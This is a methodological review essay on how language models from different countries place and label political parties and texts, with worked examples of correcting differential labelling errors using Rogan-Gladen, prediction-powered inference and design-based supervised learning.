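GPT-3.5's placements matched manifesto scores less closely in Southern European and Slavic-speaking countries. The manifesto scores are a more likely cause than gaps in the model's information about those countries. When the researchers calculated left-right scores from the manifestos with a different formula, the correlation rose almost to the level for experts. And if the model had less information about those countries, its match with experts and voters should have been weaker there too, but that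 match did not vary much by region.

Di Leo and colleagues repeated the exercise with other models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B performed about as well as the American models, while several other open models did poorly. This is early evidence that a Chinese model can place European parties competently, though the test covered only one Chinese company. GPT-3.5 was poor at tracking how parties moved over time, as were the existing human measures. Ranking parties well for one year is therefore weak evidence that a model can show whether they have moved right.

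### Nine models on the Middle East and North Africa

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, studied parties in the Middle East and North Africa, which are less well documented than European ones. Many never publish a manifesto, and expert surveys rarely cover the region. Gara, an independent researcher, treated each model as one expert on a panel. Five models were American (Claude, GPT, Grok and Google's Gemini and Gemma) and four were Chinese (DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen).

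The models placed 80 parties from 15 countries on up to 16 scales, each running from -10 to +10. Some scales, such as state control against free markets, would suit any country. Others were specific to the region, such as pan-Arabism, attitudes to Iran, and whether to divide power among religious communities. If a scale did not apply to a party, Gara left the score blank, because a zero would have counted the party as centrist. Each model scored the parties separately in a new conversation, with a written definition of each scale but no documents about the parties.

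The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, or 0.87 when only the order of the scores is used. Part of this agreement reflects how different the parties are, since any informed rater will place Hezbollah and Israel's Likud far apart on many scales. Two models' scores for the same party still differed by about two points on average. Claude agreed most with the other models and Grok agreed least. Both are American, and the four Chinese models fell between them.

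Adding the written definitions also changed the scores, by 1.8 points on average for the parties that Gemini and Grok had first scored without them. One model had placed Likud at +4 on liberal democracy, apparently because the party competes in elections, but changed the score to -3 once the definition specified that conduct in power also counted. The average gap between Gemini and Grok fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and a larger comparison of eight models showed a similar fall. The definitions made the models more consistent with each other, although they could have done so by moving all their scores towards Gara's own view.

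### Gaps within and between countries

Gara tested for an effect of developer origin by comparing two averages. The within-group gap is the average difference between two models from the same country, and the between-group gap is the average difference between an American and a Chinese model. For example, if two American models give a party +2 and +4, and two Chinese models give it +6 and +8, the within-group gap is 2. The between-group gap is 4, because the four American-Chinese pairs differ by 4, 6, 2 and 4 points. If origin made no difference, the two gaps would be about equal when averaged over many parties.

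These are the five scales with the largest differences, with pan-Arabism added for comparison:

| Scale | Difference | Between-group gap | Within-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance towards the regime | 0.29 | 3.02 | 2.74 |
| Federalism | 0.25 | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Attitude to Iran | 0.23 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| Civil liberties | 0.20 | 2.16 | 1.96 |
| Sectarian power-sharing | 0.18 | 4.11 | 3.93 |
| Pan-Arabism | 0.04 | 3.17 | 3.13 |

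(Gara calculated the differences before rounding.)

The largest difference is 0.29 on a 21-point scale. Alignment with the West is not among the five largest, so its difference can be no more than about 0.18. Chinese and American models express quite different stances on relations between China and the United States, but those stances seem to have had little effect when the models placed parties for or against the West.

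However, the groups' averages could differ by more than the small difference between the gaps suggests. When individual models already vary widely, moving one whole group by a point or so barely changes the typical gap. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of about 1.5 points between the averages would raise the gap from 2.74 to 3.02. Gara does not report the groups' average scores, so neither the size nor the direction of any difference between them is known.

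The sample is small, with four Chinese and five American models, and two of the American models come from Google. The comparison is good evidence against a large difference between Chinese and American models in how they place these parties, but it cannot rule out a modest one.

### Which regime a party supports

The models' placements differed most for Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's Ba'athist government and then took power. On the scale of support for the regime, five models placed it at -9 or -10 (strongly against) and four placed it between +7 and +8 (strongly in favour). Each cluster included both American and Chinese models.

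All the models' explanations described the group as having toppled the old government and now running the country, but some models scored its stance towards the old government and others its stance towards the one it was building. The nine scores average about -2, a score that no model gave. The models split in a similar way on Ennahda, a Tunisian party that opposes President Kais Saied's government but defends the constitutional order of 2011 that came before it.

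Gara had three language models classify the causes of the 22 widest disagreements on this scale. The models attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. These shares are only a rough guide because language models did the classifying. But the Syrian case alone shows that models can disagree widely for reasons other than politics or ignorance. A researcher could resolve that disagreement by specifying which regime the question means, although that choice may itself be political.

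The models agreed least on several of the scales that matter most in the region. The average gap between models was 4.03 points for sectarian power-sharing (with only 11 parties), 3.16 for pan-Arabism and 2.90 for stance towards the regime, compared with 2.00 for the economic scale and 1.82 for the social one. Hezbollah's scores on sectarian power-sharing varied widely because its rhetoric opposes sectarian quotas while its support comes from one religious community. The models agreed most on the Palestinian question, with an average gap of 1.33. Parties in the region state their positions on it loudly and often.

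### Memory and documents

In an early trial, one of the models also scored parties from cited documents, such as charters and speeches. For the 117 scores it also gave from memory, the two sets differed by an average of 3.7 points and had a correlation of 0.65. By comparison, each model differed from the rest of the panel by only 1.9 to 2.3 points on average. Using documents therefore changed the model's scores more than replacing it with another company's model did.

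This shows that placing a party from memory and scoring its texts can give quite different results, so agreement between American and Chinese models on placements is weak evidence that they would label the parties' speeches alike. The difference does not show which version was right, because a party's charter may not reflect what the party does in office, and a model's memory may include useful reporting about its conduct.

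Gara alone chose the study's scales, wrote the definitions and produced the only human scores so far, so agreement with those scores does not independently confirm that the models are accurate. All nine models were also trained on overlapping text. If English-language news coverage had skewed all their scores for a party in the same direction, they would agree on a wrong score, and no statistic based only on their answers could detect the error.

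### Manifesto coding in 32 languages

*Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, November 2026) provides the large human benchmark that Gara's study lacks. The benchmark consists of 150,000 statements from 513 election manifestos in 48 countries and 32 languages that the Manifesto Project's coders had already labelled. Models read each statement in its original language and chose one of 56 codes, which belong to seven broad domains such as the economy or external relations.

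Eight models from four companies labelled the same 30,000 statements. The table gives the share for which each model chose exactly the same code as the human coder:

| Company | Country | Cheaper model | Cheaper model, more reasoning | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 34.1% | 34.9% | 44.1% |
| Google | United States | 31.9% | 34.6% | 48.4% |
| Alibaba | China | 30.7% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
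| Mistral | France | 20.9% | 34.6% | 30.9% |

At the standard settings, the French models did much worse than the others, but Li and Fang had switched off reasoning for both Mistral models and let the others reason a little before answering. With more reasoning, all four cheaper models, including Mistral's, scored between 33% and 35%. A researcher who compared only the standard settings could easily have mistaken a difference in configuration for a difference between countries.

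The scores look low partly because the codes are hard to tell apart. The models chose the correct domain more often, and the four stronger ones did so 53% to 65% of the time. The cheaper models picked the right code only 50% to 55% of the time even when Li and Fang gave them the correct domain and listed only its codes. Trained human coders also often miss the official code. Li and Fang recalculated results from an earlier study of coders labelling short extracts, and found that the coders matched the official code for 47% of statements in a British text and 60% in one from New Zealand. The best models scored not far below that, although on different texts. A smaller model that the Manifesto Project had trained on its own labelled statements scored 51.9% on part of the collection, compared with 33.7% for OpenAI's cheaper model.

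Models from all three countries made some of the same mistakes. The most common mistake for all eight models was labelling statements against economic growth as "environmental protection". OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, and the cheaper Mistral model, also often labelled statements about political authority as having no political content. Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed many of these errors.

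Some of the mistakes would affect a party's left-right score. The Manifesto Project's RILE index counts "incentives" for business as right-wing and "market regulation" as left-wing, and Alibaba's cheaper model labelled 26.5% of the incentives statements as market regulation. If incentives made up 10% of a manifesto, that error alone would lower its RILE score by about 5.3 points, making the party look further left. Missing the statements about political authority, which RILE also counts as right-wing, lowers the score too. Other errors raise it. Mistral's stronger model moved a quarter of the statements praising democracy, which RILE counts as left-wing, into a category that RILE ignores. The overall effect therefore depends on both the manifesto's content and the model that labels it.

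Li and Fang raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, from 0 to 0.7. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but between 24% and 36% of the individual labels changed. The same randomness could cause labels from two models developed in different countries to differ on many statements, so a researcher should first measure how often each model's labels change when it codes the same statements again.

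### Partisan associations in the United States and India

A model's associations with particular parties could also influence its labels, especially when a text or instruction names a party. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured such associations for American and Indian politics. They gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader, and asked which sentence was more logically plausible. For example, one sentence might link Republicans to embezzlement and the other Democrats. They also swapped the order of the sentences.

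Across all the models, the Democrats received 600 positive associations and 43 negative ones, while the Republicans received 48 positive and 580 negative. The pattern was less one-sided for India, where the governing BJP received the most associations of both kinds. Narendra Modi's associations were balanced, while those of Atal Bihari Vajpayee, an earlier BJP prime minister, were mostly positive.

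Four of the models were American and two were French, both from Mistral. Mistral Large split the American parties as completely as GPT-4o did, so it was no more neutral about American politics. The study included no Chinese or Indian models, and the researchers prompted the models only in English. They suggest that Western-centred training data made the pattern stronger for the United States. If so, a model might be less biased about a country that its training data covers less, though it could also be less accurate.

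These results do not measure accuracy, because neither sentence in a pair is the correct choice, so they do not show that a model would label texts wrongly. The forced choice also exaggerates the bias, because a model with only a slight preference for one party could choose it every time and be counted the same as a model with a strong preference. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and so has an interest in finding problems. The results are still a reason to test whether party names affect a model's labels, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers did with Austrian manifestos.

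### Home advantage, language and unfamiliar parties

If origin mattered for political knowledge, models might know the parties of their own region best. German public bodies often choose a German model on a similar assumption, according to Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026). In *MÖVE*, a set of tests from Germany's federal printing company, they asked 39 models (18 American, 16 European and five Chinese) to reproduce 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties.

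DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini were the most accurate, each with 67.1% of positions correct. The best European model, Mistral Small 3.1, reached 64.5%, and there was no sign that models did better on parties from their own region. Accuracy depended more on a model's size than on its region, especially among the European models, where the median was 31.2% for small models and about 59% for medium-sized and large ones. Many of the 64 parties must be small ones that people rarely write about, so these results probably understate how well models know the main German parties.

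Li and Fang's results show no home advantage either. These are the shares of exact matches for the four stronger models in eight of the 32 languages:

| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8 Max | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 51.8% | 53.2% | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| Turkish | 47.6% | 52.4% | 42.8% | 31.4% |
| Korean | 46.5% | 55.1% | 39.8% | 24.5% |
| Hebrew | 44.5% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
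| English | 42.3% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 30.0% |
| Polish | 41.0% | 50.3% | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| French | 39.9% | 44.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% |
| Greek | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% | 23.0% |

The French model did worse in French than in English, and trailed OpenAI's model by 14 points in French, compared with 13 points overall. The American models did no better in English than in Turkish or Hebrew. The four models ranked in the same order in every language except Greek, which was the hardest of the eight languages for all four. The collection has no Chinese-language manifestos, so it cannot be used to test whether Alibaba's model would have an advantage in Chinese.

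Errors in these tests are therefore only weakly related to where the model was developed. They depend more on the model's size and settings, and on how clearly the coding scheme separates its categories. Language also matters, but English was not the easiest language and smaller languages were not always harder. The evidence on unfamiliar party systems is mixed. GPT-4 recognised American parties best, and Gara's panel disagreed most on several scales specific to the Middle East. However, that disagreement does not necessarily indicate error, and some of it came from ambiguous questions.

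None of these studies fully separates the effects of language and party system. All the Greek manifestos in Li and Fang's collection come from one country, so the low scores could reflect the language, the Greek parties, the mix of topics or the habits of the people who coded the manifestos. The Spanish manifestos come from seven countries and would allow a better test. If a model's accuracy varied widely between those countries, language could not explain the variation, but Li and Fang report their results only by language.

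## What labelling errors do to a cross-national study and how to correct them

All language models make errors when they label political texts, and the developer's country is a poor predictor of how many. In a study that compares countries, these errors may also be differential, meaning that the model makes more errors, or different kinds of errors, on one country's texts than on another's.

### A gap that does not exist

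Suppose a researcher has one model label 10,000 parliamentary speeches from country A and 10,000 from country B as right-wing or not. In both countries, 40% of the speeches really are right-wing. Two rates describe the model's errors. Sensitivity is the share of right-wing speeches that the model labels right-wing, and specificity is the share of the other speeches that it correctly leaves out. (All the figures are invented.)

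| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing speeches | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Right-wing speeches labelled right-wing | 3,600 | 2,800 |
| Other speeches labelled right-wing | 600 | 300 |
| Share labelled right-wing | 42% | 31% |

The model finds an 11-point gap between two identical parliaments, A and B. This could happen if right-wing speakers in A mostly call for lower taxes, which the model recognises easily, while those in B combine nationalism with support for higher welfare spending, which it often misses.

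In A, the model wrongly adds 600 speeches and misses 400, so its figure is 2 points too high. In B, it wrongly adds 300 and misses 1,200, so its figure is 9 points too low. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the distortion in a comparison equals the difference between the two net errors, which here is 2 - (-9) = 11 points.

Labelling errors can create a false difference between countries even when accuracy is high. The model labels 90% of the speeches correctly in A and 85% in B, or 87.5% overall, which many researchers would accept. Even if it were 90% accurate in both countries, it would produce shares of 50% in A and 30% in B if all its errors in A were speeches wrongly given the label and all its errors in B were speeches it missed. The true share is 40% in both.

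Crayton found a similar problem in an experiment on language models' answers to questions about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer judged whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score was 0.916, but its false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six versions of the prompt. Those rates come from small samples and could differ by chance. In a larger test, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher under one prompt than under another according to the scorer, but only 2.3 points higher according to a second language model used as the reference. The experiment compared prompts rather than countries, and no human checked the reference labels, but unequal error rates would distort a comparison between countries in the same way.

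A larger sample makes the researcher more certain of a wrong answer, because it narrows the confidence interval without removing the false gap. The usual 95% interval for that gap would run from about 7 to 15 points with 1,000 speeches per country, and from about 10 to 12 with 10,000. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

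Errors that occur at the same rate in both countries also distort the comparison, but less severely. If the labelling model had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both countries, and the true shares were 40% and 20%, the measured shares would be 42% and 26%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16.

Labelling errors distort estimates of rare categories most. If only 2% of speeches in each country were far-right, a model with the error rates in the table would label 11.6% of speeches in A and 6.3% in B as far-right, because false positives from the other 98% would outnumber the real cases.

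### Working backwards from the error rates

A researcher who knows the two error rates can recover the true share. If p is the true share, the model reports:

observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 - specificity) × (1 - p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed share + specificity - 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. In the example it gives:

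A: (0.42 + 0.90 - 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.32 ÷ 0.80 = 40%

B: (0.31 + 0.95 - 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.26 ÷ 0.65 = 40%

The researcher needs separate sensitivity and specificity rates for each country. Correcting both countries' results with the average rates (80% and 92.5%) would give 47.6% for A and 32.4% for B, increasing the false gap from 11 points to 15.

The error rates also have to come from texts like those in the study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong. For one prompt in Crayton's experiment, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were right in a sample that deliberately included many difficult answers, compared with 96% in a representative sample.

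Even with a representative sample, the correction can be too imprecise to use. Crayton estimated the error rates from 48 answers per prompt and used them to correct a difference of 11.3 points. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from -14.6 to +19.7. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and dividing by a number below 1 magnifies any uncertainty. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the labelling model does no better than chance and the correction is undefined.

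### Correcting an average with hand-labelled speeches

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes better use of the same hand labels. The researcher has people label a random sample of the speeches and measures the model's average error on them. Counting "right-wing" as 1 and everything else as 0, the estimator for an average is:

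estimate = average model label in the corpus - average of (model label - hand label) in the sample

Suppose local coders label 200 random speeches from each country. In A they would find, on average, 12 speeches that the model wrongly added and eight that it missed. In B they would find six and 24. The estimates are then:

A: 0.42 - (12 - 8) ÷ 200 = 40%

B: 0.31 - (6 - 24) ÷ 200 = 40%

Real samples vary by chance, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. With n hand-labelled speeches and N speeches labelled only by the model, the 95% interval is:

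estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model label - hand label) ÷ n + variance of model labels ÷ N)

N is usually so large that the second term hardly matters, so the interval's width depends mainly on how many speeches people have labelled and how closely the model agrees with their labels. In the example, the interval for the gap between A and B is about ±6.9 points. It would be ±9.6 points if the researcher used the 400 hand labels alone, and about ±9.0 if the researcher used them to estimate sensitivity and specificity and then applied the earlier formula.

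An interval of ±6.9 points is narrow enough to show that the gap of 11 is false, but too wide to reliably detect a real gap of five. Narrowing it to ±3 would take about 1,300 hand-labelled speeches per country, compared with about 2,050 without the model. In this example, the model reduces the hand-labelling by over a third, but coders still have to do most of it.

The method does not require the model to be accurate, but it assumes that the hand-labelled speeches and the rest of the corpus are random draws from the same population, and that the model is independent of the hand labels. A researcher who rewrites the prompt until the model does well on those 200 speeches breaks the second assumption, because the model's errors on them will no longer be typical. The method also treats the hand labels as correct. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked the method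 and confirmed that its intervals contain the true value as often as they should, unlike those from an earlier correction by Wang and colleagues.

Each country needs its own hand labels, because applying the same correction to every country doesn't change the gaps between them. The model's figures for countries A and B are 3.5 points too low on average. Adding 3.5 points to both would correct the overall average but leave the gap between them at 11 points.

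### Correcting a regression

Researchers often want to know whether speeches in country B are more right-wing than speeches in country A after accounting for party, year and topic. To test this, they can run a regression with country as one of several explanatory variables. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a proof that if labelling errors correlate with such variables, the regression gives wrong results however small the average error is.

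Prediction-powered inference also works for regressions. An alternative is design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for social scientists. It gives every speech a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (R ÷ π) × (hand label - prediction)

R is 1 if a coder labelled the speech by hand and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the speech for hand-labelling. If the researcher selects 200 of 10,000 speeches at random, π is 0.02. When the model misses a right-wing speech and a coder catches it, the corrected label is 0 + (1 ÷ 0.02) × (1 - 0) = 50. When the model wrongly labels a speech right-wing and a coder corrects it, the corrected label is 1 + 50 × (0 - 1) = -49.

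These numbers make sense only in aggregate, because each hand-labelled speech represents 50 in the corpus. In B, the coders would find about 24 speeches that the model missed and six that it wrongly added. The corrected labels would add up to 24 × 50 − 6 × 50 = 900 more than the model's labels, raising the average from 31% to 40%. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels instead of the model's. With country as the only variable, the estimated difference would fall from 11 points to about zero.

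In this calculation the prediction is the language model's label, so the result is the same as with prediction-powered inference. Egami and colleagues instead train a statistical model to predict the hand label from the language model's label and other information, such as the speaker's party. They divide the corpus into parts and predict the labels in each part using hand labels from the other parts, so that no speech influences its own prediction.

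The key assumption is that the researcher knows each document's probability of selection and that none of these probabilities is zero. The probabilities can differ, so a researcher can select more speeches from a small party and let the formula adjust for it. The method requires the whole corpus to be available from the start. Egami and colleagues present it for regressions in which the label is the outcome, not an explanatory variable. It does not improve the label of any particular speech.

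### How well the corrections work

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. In one, GPT-3 labelled bills in the US Congress by whether they were about the economy, and a regression related the labels to three traits of the legislators who proposed them. Only the corrected labels and the hand labels alone gave reliable confidence intervals. The corrected labels reduced the typical error by 14% compared with hand labels alone, and by 31% when GPT-3 was given five examples first.

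The tests on the other 17 datasets estimated simple shares, using 100 hand labels for each dataset. In a misinformation task, the language model was right 77.6% of the time, but the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials, compared with 96.2% after correction. In a task where the model was right only 60.8% of the time, the correction also produced reliable intervals, but the estimates were barely more precise than those from the 100 hand labels alone.

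*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets, using labels from DeepSeek, Claude and two other models. On average, both methods came closer to the correct regression results than hand labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning was usually more precise, but on one dataset it did worse than both alternatives, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. The texts were short and in English or German, so the minimum may be higher for long speeches in other languages.

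The largest test, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. It tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos are economically further right than Labour ones. Without correction, the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. With some models, the rate of wrong conclusions exceeded 65% on tasks such as labelling the ideology of tweets. The rate was above 50% even on some tasks with F1 scores above 0.93.

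The corrections reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing hand labels and model labels. Using 1,000 hand labels alone worked best overall, with wrong conclusions for about 20% of the hypotheses.

This partly conflicts with the other two studies, which found that corrected model labels beat hand labels alone. One reason may be that those studies measured how close an estimate came to the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often a significance test gave the right result. Another may be that poor labels can make an estimate worse. In the example of A and B, prediction-powered inference becomes less precise than hand labels alone once the model mislabels roughly a quarter of the speeches. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's labels less weight when they predict the hand labels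 badly, and none if they are useless. It is therefore safer when a researcher does not know in advance how well a model will label speeches from a foreign parliament.

All these methods depend on good human labels in every language studied. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) points out that researchers turn to language models because such labels are hard to get.

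### What models from other countries can add

A cheaper option is to add models from other countries and take a majority vote. This helps only if the models make different errors. Suppose five models each detect 70% of the right-wing speeches in B. A majority vote would detect about 84% if their errors were independent, but still only 70% if they all missed the same speeches.

A standard formula expresses how much independent information a group of n raters provides when the average correlation between their errors is r:

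effective number of raters = n ÷ (1 + (n - 1) × r)

Nine models whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent raters (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.6)). Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number of raters cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlated across nine models from American, Chinese and French companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen, at 71.8%.

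Models from different countries sometimes made similar errors. The errors of the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek correlated at 0.56, more strongly than those of two OpenAI models (0.44). Among the American models, the correlation was 0.60 for Claude and Gemini but 0.16 for Gemini and a version of Llama. The task was not political, and models from different countries may differ more on texts about Taiwan or Xinjiang. Even so, a researcher should measure the correlation rather than assume it is low.

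The effective number of independent judges does not measure accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but was right 91.5% of the time.

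Hossain and colleagues also found that treating every model's vote as a separate observation can produce false confidence. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a difference was statistically significant when each vote was counted separately but not when each item was counted once. If nine models label the same 1,000 speeches, the sample size is still 1,000 rather than 9,000.

Disagreement between models helps to identify difficult texts, but agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. The texts they disagree on include the ambiguous ones for which Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting bounds. But the unanimous models were still wrong 9.1% of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent. In the invented example, a Chinese model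 that produced 43% for A and 32% for B would seem to confirm the American model's false gap.

Researchers can also use disagreement between models to choose which speeches to label by hand. They could select at random 10% of the speeches on which two models disagree and 1% of the rest, then use those probabilities in design-based supervised learning. Checking only the disagreements would miss every error the two models share, and it would violate the method's key assumption that every speech has some chance of being selected.

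Extra models also give researchers more results to choose from. By picking one of their 18 models and a suitable prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Researchers who use several models should decide beforehand how to combine them and report all the results.

### Reducing errors before correcting them

Several precautions can make the model's labelling errors smaller or more similar across countries, which makes corrections work better. Few of these precautions have been tested for ideology labels.

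**Locally written definitions** are meant to reduce the risk that a model applies an American idea of "right" to another country's politics. Gara's definitions brought models' scores slightly closer together, but no test has shown that local definitions make ideology labels more accurate. Separate definitions can also make scores impossible to compare across countries, because "right-wing by Polish standards" and "right-wing by American standards" are different measurements. It is safer to use one narrow definition everywhere, such as support for lower taxes and less redistribution, and to illustrate it with examples from each country. Local knowledge also matters for the hand labels. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark covering the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, found that models are better at spotting surface errors than at spotting errors that require local cultural interpretation.

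**Anchoring vignettes** address the risk that the same score means different things in different countries. According to Gara, King and colleagues proposed them for comparing answers across cultures. All raters score the same short descriptions of invented people or parties, as the experts did in De la Cerda and colleagues' study. Differences between their ratings show how each rater uses the scale.

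A researcher could apply the idea to a language model by writing short speeches that express positions of 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and adapting them to each country. Suppose the model scores them 3 and 7 in country A, but 4 and 7 in country B. In B, the model's stretch is (7 - 4) ÷ (7 - 3) = 0.75, and its shift is 4 - 0.75 × 3 = 1.75. If the model scores a real speech from B at 5.5, the corrected score is (5.5 - 1.75) ÷ 0.75 = 5.

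This works only if the adapted speeches express the same position and the model treats them like real ones. There seem to be no published tests of vignettes on language models, so for now they are better for flagging possible errors than for correcting them. They also cannot fix a scale that has no common meaning. Gara's example is alignment with the West, which is a basic security strategy for an Israeli party but a contested ideological choice for an Arab one.

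Vignettes may be most useful for the human coders. If coders in A and B use different thresholds for "right-wing", every correction described above will carry that difference into the final result. Having both teams label the same translated speeches would reveal the difference.

**Removing author and party names** helps keep source cues from affecting the labels, as party names did in the experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers. But names often appear within a speech as well as above it, and a model may recognise a well-known speaker even without them. Researchers can label a sample with and without names to check whether the labels change more for some parties than for others.

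**Comparing original and translated texts** helps to separate a language problem from a political one. The model labels the same hand-labelled speeches in the original language and in English. If sensitivity in B rises from 70% to 85% in translation, the original language was causing errors. If it stays at 70%, the errors probably come from how the model interprets the country's politics or from an unclear definition. Translation can also make labels less accurate, as it seems to have done when t'Serstevens and colleagues labelled the sentiment of Swedish tweets. No comparable test seems to exist for ideology labels.

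**Fixing the version of the labelling model** prevents a change in the model from looking like a difference between countries. If a company updates the model after the researcher has labelled country A but before country B, the two sets of labels come from different versions. Researchers who study automated essay marking know this risk, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests whether new versions mark more severely than old ones. If a company withdraws a version partway through a study, the researcher should label both countries again with the new one. A fixed version still makes errors, but they are repeatable.

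A model can also be stricter with some groups or questions than with others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, to estimate how severe each rater is and whether that severity changes. Models in the study interpreted the most severe questions about hate speech more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. A single adjustment for a model's overall severity would therefore not have been enough.

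### A procedure for one model and a foreign corpus

A researcher with one model and speeches from another country could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one dimension, write a definition with examples from each country, and decide how small a gap the study needs to detect.
2. Have local coders label a pilot sample of perhaps 100 speeches per country. Use it to improve the definition, test translation and the removal of names, and choose a model if several are available. In Baumann and colleagues' study, choosing the best model for each task in this way reduced wrong conclusions by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.
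3. Fix the model version, host, settings and prompt, and write down the planned analysis. Then label the whole corpus, mixing the countries together so that any unannounced change to the model affects both.
4. Draw a new random sample from each country with known probabilities. Take at least 200 speeches per country, and many more if the expected gap is small. Leave out the pilot speeches, because they have already influenced the prompt.
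5. Have two local coders label each speech without seeing the model's label, and give both countries' coders a shared set of translated speeches to check that they apply the same standard.
6. Report sensitivity and specificity for each country, and the gap before and after correction, with a confidence interval. Use prediction-powered inference (preferably PPI++) for averages and either method for regressions. If the study also compares parties or periods, check the error rates for those groups too.

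A study that follows these steps needs only one model if the corrected interval is narrow enough to answer the question. The correction removes the model's average error, whether it comes from the developer's country, the query language or an unfamiliar party system, so adding a Chinese or French model would at most make the estimate more precise. One model is also enough to find speeches for a person to read, if the researcher draws no conclusions from the speeches the model misses.

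Without local hand labels, labels from one model are not enough to support a claim that countries differ. Repeating the labelling with models from other developers can show whether the result depends on the choice of model, but not whether it is correct. The researcher can still calculate how large the differential error would have to be to explain the gap. In the example, if specificity is 90% in A and 95% in B, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 70% accounts for all 11 points. Unless the researcher can rule out a drop of that size, the study has shown only that the model's labels differ between the two parliaments.
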